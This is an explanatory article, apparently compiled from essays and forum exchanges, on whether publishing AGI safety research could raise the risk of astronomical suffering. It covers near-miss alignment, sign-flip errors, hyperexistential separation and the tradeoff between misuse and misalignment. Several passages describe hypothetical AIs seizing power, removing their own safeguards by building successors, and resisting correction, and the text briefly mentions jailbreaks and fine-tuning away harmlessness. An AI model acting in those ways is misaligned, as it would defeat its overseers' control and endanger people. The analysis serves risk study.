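# Can publishing technical AGI safety research raise the risk of astronomical suffering, and how can authors tell which papers are safe to publish?

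## Background: suffering risks, safety research and the path from a paper to an outcome

Technical AGI safety research is work on how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without causing a catastrophe. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Most people who do this research hope to prevent human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some writers worry that part of this work could raise the risk of another kind of catastrophe, a future with suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. If they are right, publishing a sound and well-meant safety paper could do harm. The literature on this question is small and consists largely of essays and forum exchanges. Most of its claims rest on argument rather than empirical findings.

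### Suffering risks

A suffering risk (s-risk) is usually defined as a risk of "events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". Althaus and Gloor gave this definition in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). The Center is a research group whose main aim is to reduce s-risks.

The meaning of "significant" in definitions of s-risks has changed over time. Early accounts used past suffering as the comparison. Daniel's 2017 talk *Why s-risks are the worst existential risks* set the threshold at more suffering than Earth has seen so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk later revised its definition to require suffering that is significant relative to expected future suffering, or more exactly to the part of it that present actions could influence. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) still quotes a definition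 similar to Daniel's.

The old definition had two drawbacks. First, it could classify a happy civilisation spread over many galaxies as an s-risk, because it might have so many members that their occasional headaches added up to more pain than the whole of Earth's history. Calling that future an s-risk suggested that someone ought to prevent it, which the Center had never meant. Second, the definition included risks too minor, relative to the others, to be a sensible priority even for people who care about suffering above all else, and this made the whole category look unimportant. Under the revised definition, the worse the future one expects, the more suffering an event must involve to qualify.

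*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts s-risks by how they come about. In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a side effect of pursuing some other goal. For example, an advanced AI might run enormous numbers of simulations to learn about human psychology, and the simulated minds might be able to suffer. Factory farming also causes suffering as a side effect, but Baumann does not count it as an s-risk because its scale is several orders of magnitude too small. In an agential s-risk, an agent causes suffering on purpose, out of malice, as retribution or to carry out a threat. For example, one side in an escalating war might threaten to bring about a worst-case outcome unless the other yields, and then do it. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. For example, wild animal suffering might be common on many planets. If people spread wildlife to other planets by terraforming them, that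 would be an incidental s-risk. Baumann finds natural s-risks the least worrying of the three, and the debate about safety papers is almost entirely about the other two.

All of this is speculative, and Baumann offers his own examples as informed guesses. Many scenarios also assume that digital minds could suffer, which DiGiovanni calls philosophically controversial in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. Sotala and Gloor, in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), rate s-risks as comparable to extinction in both severity and probability, while DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction. Both can be true, since the worst s-risks are only a subset of all s-risks, but neither estimate is based on observed frequencies.

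### Why preventing extinction can raise the risk of suffering

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as one that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Althaus and Gloor object that this term covers very different outcomes. In their example, an event adds 10^25 unhappy beings to a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. That future still realises nearly all of its potential, so the event is hardly an existential catastrophe, even though its victims outnumber today's human population by more than a quadrillion to one. Human extinction, by contrast, would be an existential catastrophe, but if nothing took humanity's place, it would also prevent space settlement and any suffering that might come with it.

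The Center on Long-Term Risk article compares work against extinction to buying lottery tickets over possible futures. A few tickets are utopias, many are mixed, and some are horrible. The point can be put in symbols. Let H and S be the amounts of happiness and suffering one expects if humanity survives, and let N be one's exchange rate, the number of units of happiness it takes to make up for one unit of suffering. If an empty future counts as zero, then raising the chance of survival by Δp changes the expected value of the future by

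Δp × (H − N × S).

This is positive only if H/S is greater than N. Someone who expects a hundred units of happiness for every unit of suffering should welcome the change if N is 10 and regret it if N is 1,000. Whatever N is, expected suffering rises by Δp × S, which is the basic sense in which reducing one risk can raise the other. People disagree about H/S as well as N. Althaus and Gloor report that notable members of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, put H/S at a million to one. Althaus and Gloor consider that far too high, but agree that the ratio is probably above one if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally.

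The formula holds S fixed, but real measures often change it. Althaus and Gloor think that work on global stability plausibly improves both the odds of survival and the quality of what follows, whereas disaster shelters might save humanity but leave it to rebuild with worse values and fiercer arms races. A nuclear war that killed everyone would also end any prospect of settling space, but an AI that killed everyone might settle space for its own purposes and create suffering minds as workers or in simulations. Preventing an AI catastrophe could therefore remove an s-risk as well as an extinction risk, depending on what the AI would have done with its power and what people would do if they kept control.

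### Whose values the question depends on

Downside-focused values are moral views that in practice prioritize preventing bad futures over creating very good ones. Upside-focused values have the opposite priority. Suppose 99% of a vast population lives extremely well and 1% suffers terribly. An upside-focused view may consider this future well worth bringing about, while a strongly downside-focused view may not.

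The definitions include the words "in practice" because the classification depends on facts as well as moral principles. Classical utilitarianism gives happiness and suffering equal weight, but it is usually upside-focused because its adherents tend to think the future has more room for new happiness than it has suffering left to prevent. A classical utilitarian who grew pessimistic enough about the future could become downside-focused without changing any moral beliefs. Some downside-focused views hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the most intense suffering. Others rest on what philosophers call the Asymmetry, which holds that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral.

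Someone who rejects all of these positions, or is undecided about them, can still regard extreme suffering as a grave harm. Knutsson argues from the ethics of risk, without relying on any general theory such as utilitarianism. He gives the example of driving a badly injured person to hospital faster than is quite safe. The small added danger to pedestrians seems justified if it spares the passenger chronic pain, but not if it only makes somebody's pleasure a little more intense. Knutsson infers that it is especially wrong to expose people to a risk of extreme suffering when they have not consented and the benefit goes to others and relieves nothing bad. Beings in a future dystopia would be in that position. He concludes that measures against extinction should generally not increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale.

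The Center for Reducing Suffering, which publishes Baumann's work, goes further and calls avoiding astronomical suffering common ground for almost all plausible value systems. This claim is credible, but only "all else equal". People who agree that such a future would be terrible can still disagree completely about how much they would give up to make it less likely. Even this limited agreement is of some use in judging a publication, because an author does not need to settle population ethics to accept that a paper that raised s-risk would do harm in that respect.

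### The 2021 exchange and the kinds of safety research

In October 2021, Michael St. Jules asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?* He observed that some futures in which AI wipes out humanity would contain little suffering, because the AI might have no use for conscious minds and no other agents left to deal with. Work that prevents extinction might therefore raise some s-risks. Steven Byrnes, who works on AGI safety and declared that as a conflict of interest, replied that he expected such research to reduce s-risks on balance. Between 3 and 7 October, their discussion moved from the field as a whole to individual publications. They nearly agreed that some papers could plausibly do harm and others could not, but they still disagreed about the proportions, and neither offered data on them.

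Byrnes suspected that part of the trouble was that they had different fields in mind. One can think of the field as an attempt at ambitious value alignment, which means giving an AI human values in full. Byrnes meant all work that reduces the risk of catastrophic accidents with AGI, including work on whether anyone should attempt ambitious value alignment at all. Such research might lead to a strong recommendation against it.

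Safety research in the broader sense includes several quite different activities. One is value learning, the study of how a machine could work out what people care about. A standard technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain observed human behaviour, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a designer specifies the reward and the system finds behaviour that earns it. If this succeeds, the machine contains a representation of human values, including some notion of suffering, and uses it to choose its actions. The worry about near misses, AIs whose goals are close to human values but wrong in a way that produces great suffering, applies most directly to value learning.

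Other researchers try to build a system that does what its user wants and accepts correction, without needing a complete theory of what is good. How much suffering results then depends heavily on who the user is. Limited-task designs also avoid the need for such a theory, by having the system do only a bounded job. Byrnes mentions related proposals, such as "microscope AI", in which people study what a trained model has learned instead of letting it act in the world.

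Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained model. A developer could use their findings to catch a dangerous goal before release, or to build a more capable system. Researchers who analyse failure modes study how a design could go wrong. Byrnes's example is a cosmic ray that flips a single bit in a computer's memory and turns an instruction to minimise suffering into one to maximise it. Researchers who work on testing develop tests that a system must pass before anyone deploys it. Such a test need not bring any AI closer to human values, so an objection to value learning may not apply to it.

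To DiGiovanni, aligning AI with human intent seems neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks. An aligned AI could serve a cruel person, and someone who expects alignment to fail could still try to influence a misaligned AI's traits, for instance by making it less prone to destructive conflict.

### From a paper to an outcome

A paper can change the amount of suffering in the future only through a series of steps. Someone writes it and releases it, and other researchers or engineers read it. Developers adopt the method, or a later method that builds on it. A system made in this way gains enough power to shape the long run. Finally, that system brings about more suffering, or less, than there would have been had the paper never appeared. For a single path of this kind, the expected effect of a published paper is roughly

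P(read) × P(adopted, if read) × P(gains power, if adopted) × ΔS,

where ΔS is the resulting difference in suffering. With one chance in ten at each of the three steps, the paper would make its difference one time in a thousand. Those numbers are only an illustration. The probabilities determine the size of the effect and ΔS determines its direction, so two people can agree entirely about how influential a paper will be and still disagree about whether to publish it. One paper may also follow several paths at once. A tester may use an interpretability method to stop a dangerous system while another laboratory uses it to improve one, and the overall effect is the sum over all the paths.

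The last steps matter most, because ΔS could be astronomically large. DiGiovanni explains why a single system might matter so much. Software can be copied, so it scales in a way that human labour cannot, and an AI might come to surpass people at solving problems. An AI with goals of its own would also have reason to protect them, because it would judge any proposed change to itself by its present goals, and a successor with different goals would usually score badly. An AI that defeated its rivals and kept people from interfering could keep its goals fixed for a very long time. If so, an author would need to predict which kinds of goals a paper makes more likely in the first systems able to do this, which is still hard but doesn't require predicting the distant future in detail.

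Authors have the most control at the start of the path from a paper to an outcome, where doing research and publishing it are separate choices. A researcher can study a problem and then publish all of the results, publish some of them, show them to a few colleagues or keep them private. St. Jules had doubts about value-learning research "or at least its publication", and he thought unpublished work on what to do was mostly harmless apart from the time it takes. He worried that published work on value learning could lead to further research and eventually to a risky attempt at ambitious value alignment, even if the original researchers had by then decided that the attempt was too dangerous. Byrnes stressed that the research is valuable because nobody can find out which approaches are prone to backfire without studying them. He also acknowledged that someone who studies failures might find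 very dangerous information and publish it.

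## The argument that nearly successful alignment could be worse than failure

St. Jules's doubts about value learning are an instance of a more general argument that Brian Tomasik makes in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. He argues that an AI whose goals almost match human values could cause much more suffering than one whose goals are unrelated to them. Research that turns complete failures into near successes might therefore raise s-risk, even if research that achieved complete success would lower it.

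Human values are a tiny part of the goals an AI could have. The standard example of an AI with some other goal is a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary system that turns everything within reach into paperclips. It would probably kill everyone, but it would have little reason to create minds. Byrnes pointed out in his exchange with St. Jules that a suffering mind is a very specific arrangement of matter. A system that optimises for something unrelated would therefore almost never produce one, unless the system itself can suffer.

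Bringing an AI's goals closer to human values changes this. People care about minds and how they fare, so an AI with roughly human goals might create enormous numbers of minds, perhaps modelled on beings that people sympathise with. If its goals were slightly wrong, those minds could have terrible lives. Tomasik calls this a near miss, though in accident prevention the term means an incident that could easily have hurt somebody but didn't.

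### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

Tomasik gives two examples. In SignFlip, an AI has a utility function V that scores every possible future in perfect accordance with human values. Its operators tell it to maximise V, but a sign error makes it maximise −V instead. It would then fill every galaxy it could reach with whatever people regard as most terrible. The more exactly V captured human values, the worse the result would be. If campaigners had persuaded most of humanity to care about insects, for example, the AI would torment insects as well as people.

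In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible. The AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the minds it creates suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Because the suffering is incidental, Tomasik expects it to be far less dense than in SignFlip, though he would still find such a universe terrifying.

A goal that protects against one of these errors may not protect against the other. An AI whose only goal was to prevent suffering would have no reason to fill the universe with minds, so MisconfiguredMinds could not happen. But a sign flip would make the AI create as much suffering as possible. An AI whose only goal was to create happiness would merely try to remove happiness after a sign flip. But if its idea of happiness was wrong, it could produce badly formed minds on a vast scale.

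Tomasik calls SignFlip a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with stray cosmic rays, and independent teams could each specify the utility function and compare results to catch a misplaced minus sign. But similar mistakes have happened. OpenAI accidentally reversed a sign while training a language model in 2019, and Tomasik describes a verbal equivalent from the 2016 American election. A Hillary Clinton campaign staffer meant to warn that an email to the campaign's chairman was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the chairman's account. Either a correct reply or pure gibberish would have prevented this.

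### Near misses without a bug

Both examples are crude, and some readers have asked for a more realistic example of a system that developers might reasonably end up with if they did 95% of the necessary alignment research. If a near miss can only come from a freak error in a nearly perfect system, the argument gives little reason to worry about ordinary research.

The best reply is that MisconfiguredMinds illustrates a common kind of error, even if its details are fanciful. A system that learns from examples what makes a life go well will learn some rule that fits them, but the rule may fail for minds unlike those in the examples. An AI that designed new minds could create a great many such minds. Suppose the system had learned to judge happiness from what people say about their lives. Even with no bugs in its code, it might then create minds that report contentment whatever they feel.

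*The moral blind spot in AI governance* describes another route, one that does not require a bug: an AI could faithfully serve present human values, which put little weight on preventing suffering, and so lock in that neglect. This is easier to imagine than SignFlip, but it only partly answers the objection, because the technical work has succeeded and the fault lies in the values people supplied. Better alignment methods would not correct that fault, and they could make the neglect more durable.

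Tomasik also looks for near misses in everyday life. He imagines an animal advocate, Anthony, who persuades Briana to care about animals. Briana concludes that wild animals mostly live in misery and campaigns to reduce their habitats, which horrifies Anthony. By his values, it would have been better if she had taken up an unrelated hobby, such as stamp collecting. A real example is the tradition of releasing captive animals as an act of mercy. It has grown into a business that exists only because people care about animals. Hunters trap birds so that customers can pay to free them, and sometimes trap the same birds again.

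These examples show that passing on part of one's values can be worse than passing on none, but not that it usually is. Tomasik presumes that human concern for animals currently prevents more suffering than it causes. He suggests, however, that machines might fail more badly than people. Human brains are much alike, and basic instincts seem to keep most people from wanting to create as much suffering as is physically possible, but an AI might lack those instincts. It would surely come to understand what its makers had meant, but this might not influence its goals.

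None of these replies gives a realistic example as bad as SignFlip. The more believable near misses produce suffering as a side effect, at a much lower density, while the worst ones require an error that makes the system pursue exactly what people most want to avoid. Examples like MisconfiguredMinds are therefore a reason to find near misses plausible, but not a reason to assume they would be as severe as SignFlip.

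### How the risk might change as research progresses

Tomasik compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve, which relates tax revenue to the tax rate. A government collects nothing at a rate of 0%, and in theory nothing at 100%, because nobody would bother to earn taxable income, so revenue must peak somewhere in between. Near-miss risk is likewise about zero if nobody does any alignment research, because AI systems then end up with goals far from human values, and it is zero if the research is perfect. Between these extremes, the risk rises to a peak and then falls.

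If R(x) is the near-miss risk after an amount x of research, one more paper of size δ changes the risk by about

R′(x) × δ,

where R′(x) is the slope of the curve at that point. The slope is positive before the peak, so the paper adds to the risk, and negative after it. The same paper could therefore do harm in one decade and good in the next. Nobody knows where the peak lies, and nobody has a way to measure x.

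The world is probably not at the far left of the curve, whatever safety researchers do. Gloor (2023) notes in *AI alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage* that AI companies would still try to align their systems if altruistically motivated researchers stopped helping. Byrnes went further, arguing that because everybody who builds an AI wants it to do what they intend, the obvious techniques would probably bring its goals close to human ones. More careful research would then mostly bring them closer still. He limited this claim to the type of AGI he considers most likely, and acknowledged that other designs might fail in more random ways. St. Jules was not convinced even for that type. He replied that an AI closer to human values might also be more likely to create sentient beings, so s-risk could keep rising as alignment improved.

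The effect on s-risk may also depend on the kind of alignment research. Gloor agrees with Tomasik that progress in alignment could turn distant failures into near misses, but adds that using an AI for one restricted task carries very different risks from teaching it human values. Two alignment papers could therefore have opposite effects on s-risk. Gloor concludes that it is hard to tell whether more alignment work raises or lowers s-risk.

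The height of the curve measures only near-miss risk, not suffering from other sources. Tomasik stresses this and does not think it obvious that near-miss AIs are worse overall. A paperclip maximizer might run simulations to solve problems, and nothing in its goals would stop it from simulating people in unbearable pain. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might at least have learned to avoid the worst forms of agony. Other near-miss AIs might misunderstand sentience so thoroughly that they would create much less of it than an aligned AI would, and perhaps less suffering too. A curve of total suffering might then have a different shape, or no peak in the middle. A commenter on the forum post *Is AI safety still neglected* applied the Laffer curve to overall risk and called slightly misaligned AI riskier than perfectly aligned AI, which is a broader claim than Tomasik's argument supports.

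*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a similar pattern, the "dangerous valley problem", which arises from developers' incentives. The paper covers large-scale accidents and misuse and does not specifically discuss suffering. A developer would not release a system that was very likely to cause a catastrophe, because the catastrophe would hurt the developer too. A very well aligned system would be mostly safe to release. At some level of alignment in between, releasing the system may be worth the risk for the developer but not for society.

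This mechanism is easier to believe than SignFlip because it needs neither a bug nor a detailed representation of human values. It also casts doubt on the left end of Tomasik's curve, where he assumes that a badly misaligned AI takes over and makes paperclips. Developers might never deploy such a system. A modest improvement in alignment could then expose the world to harms it would otherwise have avoided, including those of near misses. Not deploying a system offers only limited protection, because a developer may misjudge the risk and a very capable system might be dangerous even during training. Guest and colleagues expect that policies such as licensing could control the problem, and they consider alignment work extremely valuable overall.

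### The one-in-a-million arithmetic

Tomasik also asks whether promoting concern for suffering could itself increase expected suffering. The default future probably contains only a small part of the suffering that is physically possible, so an AI that successfully minimised suffering could remove only that part, whereas a sign flip could lead it to add an enormous amount. Someone who wants more paperclips has less to fear from a sign flip, because the future will contain few paperclips for a minimising AI to remove.

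Let 1 stand for the greatest possible amount of suffering, and suppose that the default future contains d = 10^-6, or one millionth of it. This number is only an illustration. Suppose also that an attempt to give an AI concern for suffering leads to a sign flip with probability p and otherwise removes all suffering. Expected suffering after the attempt is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

compared with d if nobody makes the attempt. The attempt therefore increases expected suffering whenever p is greater than one in a million. If p were one in 100,000, expected suffering would be ten times the default.

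The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Above all, it treats the whole probability of a sign flip as a consequence of the attempt. Other developers may try to give their systems human values whatever a particular author publishes, so some risk exists already. The relevant quantity for the author is the increase that the research causes. If the research changes the probability of a sign flip from p₀ to p₁, and changes the suffering in all other futures from d₀ to d₁, expected suffering changes by approximately

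(p₁ − p₀) − (d₀ − d₁).

Judging a single paper requires comparing the expected suffering it would add with the amount it would prevent. Suppose the existing risk of a sign flip is one in 10,000, a hundred times Tomasik's threshold. A paper that raised that risk by a thousandth of its current value would add 10^-7 to expected suffering. That is a tenth of the default suffering, so the high total risk does not by itself show that the paper does more harm than good. But a single paper would not prevent all the default suffering. If it prevented a thousandth of it, the benefit would be 10^-9, a hundredth of the harm.

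By the same formula, publishing a paper can reduce expected suffering. If a paper helped developers catch sign errors, and so halved the existing risk of one in 10,000, expected suffering would fall by 5 × 10^-5, which is fifty times all the suffering in the default future.

Tomasik's calculation also assumes that a sign flip produces the maximum possible suffering. The AI would need an accurate description of human values and great skill at pursuing its goals to do that. If it produced only a fraction f of the maximum, the threshold would rise from d to about d/f. With f at 1%, the attempt would do harm only if the probability of a sign flip exceeded about one in 10,000.

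People who value happiness as well as the absence of suffering will set the threshold higher still. Suppose success would create the greatest possible amount of happiness, again represented by 1, and let N be the exchange rate between happiness and suffering, as before. If one ignores the small default amounts, the attempt is worth making when

1 − p > N × p,

which means that p must be less than 1/(1 + N). The threshold is one half if N is 1 and about one in a thousand if N is 1,000. The one-in-a-million threshold applies only to someone who counts suffering and nothing else.

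Nobody has measured p, Tomasik's overall probability of an AI that maximises suffering. In the forum discussion *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, one participant considered a blank AI system that developers had accidentally trained on the reverse of their intended objective. The participant thought it would most likely fail to learn, and put the chance that it would kill everyone before anybody noticed at less than one in a million. After hearing this argument, another participant lowered an estimate for a catastrophe of this kind from roughly one in 3,000 to about one in 30,000. These numbers are guesses, and they don't all estimate the same thing. The one-in-a-million figure differs from p because it assumes that developers have already made the error, and it refers to everyone's death rather than to an AI that maximises suffering.

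They disagreed partly about how developers will build AGI. When training starts from a blank system, a sign error should show up while the system is still weak, and developers can switch the system off. If developers insert a written goal into a very capable system that takes it literally, a reversed sign could be disastrous immediately. The participant with the lower estimate seriously doubted that AGI would work this second way. Current practice is somewhere in between, since developers usually train a language model on a large body of text before they train it to behave as they want.

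The same participant objected to acting on a probability of one in a million when the only reason for choosing that number is discomfort with smaller ones. That would be a case of "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss determines what people do. The other replied that the worry had a concrete basis, because a major AI company had already made a sign error, and that careful programming could prevent such errors with little effort. If prevention is that easy, the expected-loss calculation supports checking for sign errors more strongly than holding back value-learning research in general.

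Tomasik suspects that concern for suffering is quite positive on balance, at least among people who can do further research on such puzzles. He is less sure that anyone should try to write that concern explicitly into an AGI.

### Hyperexistential separation

Tomasik thinks people who worry about near misses can probably do more good by promoting research on how to avoid them than by changing the total amount of alignment research. The best-known proposal for avoiding near misses is from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research. His *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017) uses "hyperexistential risk" for an AI outcome worse than everyone dying quickly. Its principle of hyperexistential separation is that an AI design should be far from any design that would produce such an outcome, meaning that no simple change would turn one into the other.

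An AI that maximises an explicit representation of full human values, V, violates the principle because flipping a single sign would make it maximise −V instead. Anyone who might want to threaten the AI could also use V to identify the worst possible outcome.

Designers can hope to stay far from any design that would produce outcomes worse than death, so that a mistake in their other precautions does not lead to one. Such designs are relatively rare, because most simple goals would lead an AI to kill people and use their atoms, and only a special kind of goal would lead it to do something worse. Designers cannot keep the same distance from ordinary catastrophes. An AI powerful enough to save the world is always close to one that would destroy it, since removing its internal limits might be enough. Yudkowsky compares this to a calculator that correctly adds 17 and 17, which is very close in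 design to one that gives −34. Engineers simply try to prevent the errors that would turn the first into the second.

One apparent solution is to add a decoy. The designers give the AI the utility function

U = V + W,

where W makes some meaningless event the worst thing that could happen. In Yudkowsky's example, the event is the appearance of a particular string of characters on a piece of paper. If the sign of U flipped, the AI would cover the universe with these pieces of paper, which would be no worse than paperclips.

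The patch fails because the AI would have a reason to remove it. Only a sign-flipped AI or someone making a threat would produce such papers, and only because W ranks them as terrible. The AI's easiest way to prevent them would therefore be to build a successor without W. That successor would have the utility function V, which a sign flip would again turn into −V. In Yudkowsky's terms, a utility function that gives an AI reason to rewrite it in this way is not reflectively consistent.

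He considers a fix in which W refers to an event that people do not care about but that would happen at least once anyway. The AI would then have a reason to keep W, because it would need to prevent the natural occurrences. But the designers would have to choose W's weight carefully, so that the AI spent only a little effort on preventing the event and did not neglect V, while W still outweighed everything in V after a sign flip.

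Yudkowsky prefers to leave the dangerous information out of an early AGI, which could carry out limited tasks and avoid any effects its operators had not approved. It would avoid terrible effects without needing a description of what makes them terrible. Reversing its goal would not direct it to any state worse than paperclips, because it would lack the information needed to find one.

This advice has a drawback, as Tomasik's comparison with the paperclip maximizer shows. An AI that does not know which experiences are agonising cannot take special care to avoid causing them, so it might cause terrible suffering by accident if the limits on its actions failed. Separation protects most directly against an AI that seeks out suffering, while protection against MisconfiguredMinds comes from the limits, which would keep the AI from creating vast numbers of minds.

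The same reasoning leads Yudkowsky to advise against general value learning in early systems. An AI with the goal "learn all human values and act on them" may not contain V at the start, but its goal contains everything it needs to work out V, including which outcomes V ranks lowest. Learning from human judgments could be safer if the people labeling the examples put death and everything worse than death in one category, "bad". The system would then have less information about which bad outcomes were the worst. Yudkowsky warns that it might still work out the difference, but thinks this step alone would move a design substantially further from hyperexistential catastrophe.

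### Which papers the argument applies to

The argument applies to a paper that makes a powerful AI more likely to represent human values in enough detail to identify, or badly misjudge, what is good and bad for minds, and more likely to use that representation to guide large-scale actions. A system that only predicts what people would hate has this information but no goal that uses it. It is still closer to a dangerous design than a system without the information.

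Methods for inferring complete human values fit this description best. St. Jules asked whether hyperexistential separation made it risky to research value learning, including inverse reinforcement learning and its cooperative version, in which a machine learns what a person wants while working with them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had brought the principle into the discussion, agreed but said many other factors mattered. Byrnes accepted that an AI with full human values would face added s-risks from sign flips and from threats by other AIs. He thought sign flips were less of a problem than they sounded, at least in the designs he had in mind. He also had the impression that current value-learning research was more about understanding concepts than about developing methods that would work for AGI.

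The description could cover a large area of research. Kumar and Garrabrant observe in *Thoughts on Human Models* that much AGI safety research relies on learning a model of human values from what people say, do or approve of. Some of these models are very narrow. For example, a system trained to predict which summaries readers prefer learns little about which experiences are worse than death. A paper on how to train such a system becomes relevant to the near-miss argument if its method would also work for values in general, or if later researchers would need the method to build a system that learns those values.

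The argument mostly doesn't apply to research on limited tasks, avoiding unapproved effects, or testing before release, and Yudkowsky recommends some of this work. A paper on detecting reversed signs can lower the risk of SignFlip without bringing any system closer to human values. Interpretability papers are harder to classify, because a method that finds an AI's representation of human values could help developers check it for errors, but could also help them connect it to the system's goals, which would make a near miss possible.

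## Other ways safety research could lead to more suffering

Safety research could add to future suffering even if it doesn't make a near miss more likely. It could help humanity survive into a future that goes badly, or make AI systems obey cruel people. It could also leave a compassionate AI open to blackmail, or lead developers to mistreat artificial minds, which might one day far outnumber people. These risks apply to research on testing, interpretability and limited-task designs as well as value learning.

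### Survival

St. Jules asked his 2021 question because preventing extinction can lead to a future in which people, and whatever they create, could suffer. This applies even to safety work aimed at reducing s-risks, because that work also makes extinction less likely.

He had in mind a single AI that takes over, leaves no rivals and has no use for suffering. If people survive instead, s-risks unrelated to a hostile AI become possible again. For example, settlers might spread wildlife to other planets. St. Jules added that human extinction could remove much of the interest in sentience from the universe, and that this interest can backfire.

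His worry has some historical support. 80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* points out that atrocities have occurred throughout human history, so it would be suspicious if they had stopped thirty years ago. They also do more damage as the people who commit them gain power. The article treats this as a reason to care about other outcomes as well as preventing extinction.

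Any paper that makes a catastrophic AGI accident less likely adds to this risk, whether it is about value learning or cosmic rays. For people with strongly downside-focused values, this could be an argument against safety research as a whole.

Its weak point is the assumption that little suffering would follow an AI takeover. Like Tomasik, DiGiovanni thinks that an uncontrolled AI making complex plans might run simulations that suffer. For example, a civilisation that wanted to avoid harmful encounters with aliens might simulate the evolution of life in detail to predict what aliens would be like, and those simulations could contain many generations of suffering animals. An AI with no living rivals on Earth could have the same motive. It also might not kill everyone. The scenarios in *The moral blind spot in AI governance* include misaligned AIs that exploit people as resources or hurt them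 to make others comply.

Let S_h be the suffering one expects if people keep control and S_u the suffering one expects if an uncontrolled AI takes over. Research that lowers the chance of a takeover by Δp changes expected suffering by

Δp × (S_h − S_u).

St. Jules's argument holds only if S_h is larger than S_u. If nine takeovers in ten led to no suffering, but the tenth led to twenty times as much as a future under human control, S_u would be twice S_h, and preventing takeovers would reduce expected suffering. If the tenth takeover led to only five times as much, S_u would be half of S_h and the argument would hold. No one has good estimates of either quantity, so the survival argument shows only that safety research could raise expected suffering.

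Another reply is that people don't yet know what matters. A participant in the same forum discussion argued that humanity's best option is a "long reflection", a period in which people think carefully about their values before making irreversible choices. Reducing extinction risk makes such a period more likely, and he thought that even people who focus on suffering should welcome it, because survivors can change course if they discover a mistake. He also warned that people who, like him, have spent years on AI safety are probably biased towards believing that it does good.

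DiGiovanni doubts that this favours preventing extinction in particular. In futures with s-risks, people with ordinary human values have often lost control, so there may be nobody who can correct course. People might also settle distant parts of space before they finish reflecting, and the distances would make it much harder to agree later. Survival is therefore most valuable if people also keep control of their AI systems and delay irreversible expansion. This strengthens the case for safety research that preserves human control, but such control has its own dangers.

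### Control by cruel or reckless people

A method that makes an AI do what its operators want will also work for operators who want something terrible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that better alignment would therefore, all else equal, reduce the risk of an AI takeover but increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A misaligned AGI might seize power for itself, but its operators couldn't rely on it to carry out a long and deliberate plan. A small group that controlled an aligned AGI could use it to carry out such a plan, and might be able to dominate everyone else.

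Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think the tradeoff follows from the meaning of alignment. An AGI aligned with every being whose interests matter morally would not serve some of them at the expense of the others. The tradeoff also depends on whether the AGI keeps following its operators when they change their minds. What they call "static" alignment, in which the AI's goals match its operators' present goals, can turn into misalignment over time. "Dynamic" alignment, in which the AI's goals continue to match as the operators' goals change, allows more elaborate misuse. Whether real methods increase misuse is therefore an empirical question. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reviewed existing techniques and known forms of misuse but did no experiments, and they call their conclusions necessarily speculative.

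The techniques they examined include learning from feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers use its scores to train the original model. Constitutional AI replaces the human feedback with feedback from a language model. Both techniques make a model more helpful and honest, and so more useful to someone with harmful aims. Developers usually train the model to be harmless as well, but a small amount of further training can undo this. The 2022 paper that introduced constitutional AI acknowledges that the method could make it easier to train "pernicious systems".

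In representation engineering, researchers identify the internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, then insert that representation into the model to strengthen the trait. The same technique can make the model less honest. Currently, only developers, people who steal a model and people who use models with openly available weights (the numbers that training produces) have the access to internal activity that this requires. Misusing feedback training requires at least permission to fine-tune the model, while any user can try a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions.

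Corrigibility, or accepting correction from outside, has a similar drawback. Operators who can correct an AI's goals can also give it worse ones. An AGI that firmly resisted misuse might prevent almost all of it, but its makers would have to give up some of their ability to redirect the AGI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suspect that an AI's degree of agency involves the same tradeoff, since a less agentic AI poses less risk of misalignment but cannot resist misuse by itself.

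They view robustness research more favourably. It aims to keep an AI's behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile, which could prevent jailbreaks, and they see no equally direct way for it to cause a misuse catastrophe. An indirect downside is that nobody could redirect a perfectly robust system whose original goals were bad. They also consider AI control promising. This field develops safeguards that should work even if an AI tries to subvert them.

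These judgments rest largely on evidence from systems well short of AGI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two studies from 2024 in which access to a language model did not significantly improve people's plans for a biological attack, compared with internet access alone. They add that 2025 reports by AI companies suggested models were becoming more useful for this. Evidence about biological attacks is also of little use for judging s-risks. The catastrophes Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss are mostly mass death and domination, and neither has to involve suffering on a cosmic scale.

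DiGiovanni describes how misuse could become an s-risk. Sadism and psychopathy tend to occur together with Machiavellianism, a disposition to manipulate people, so those who want others to suffer may be unusually good at gaining power. Other rulers might inflict extreme punishments because they believe wrongdoers deserve to suffer, or to display their power. With obedient AI systems, a ruler might need far less cooperation from other people than past tyrants did, and could arrange for the cruelty to continue after his death.

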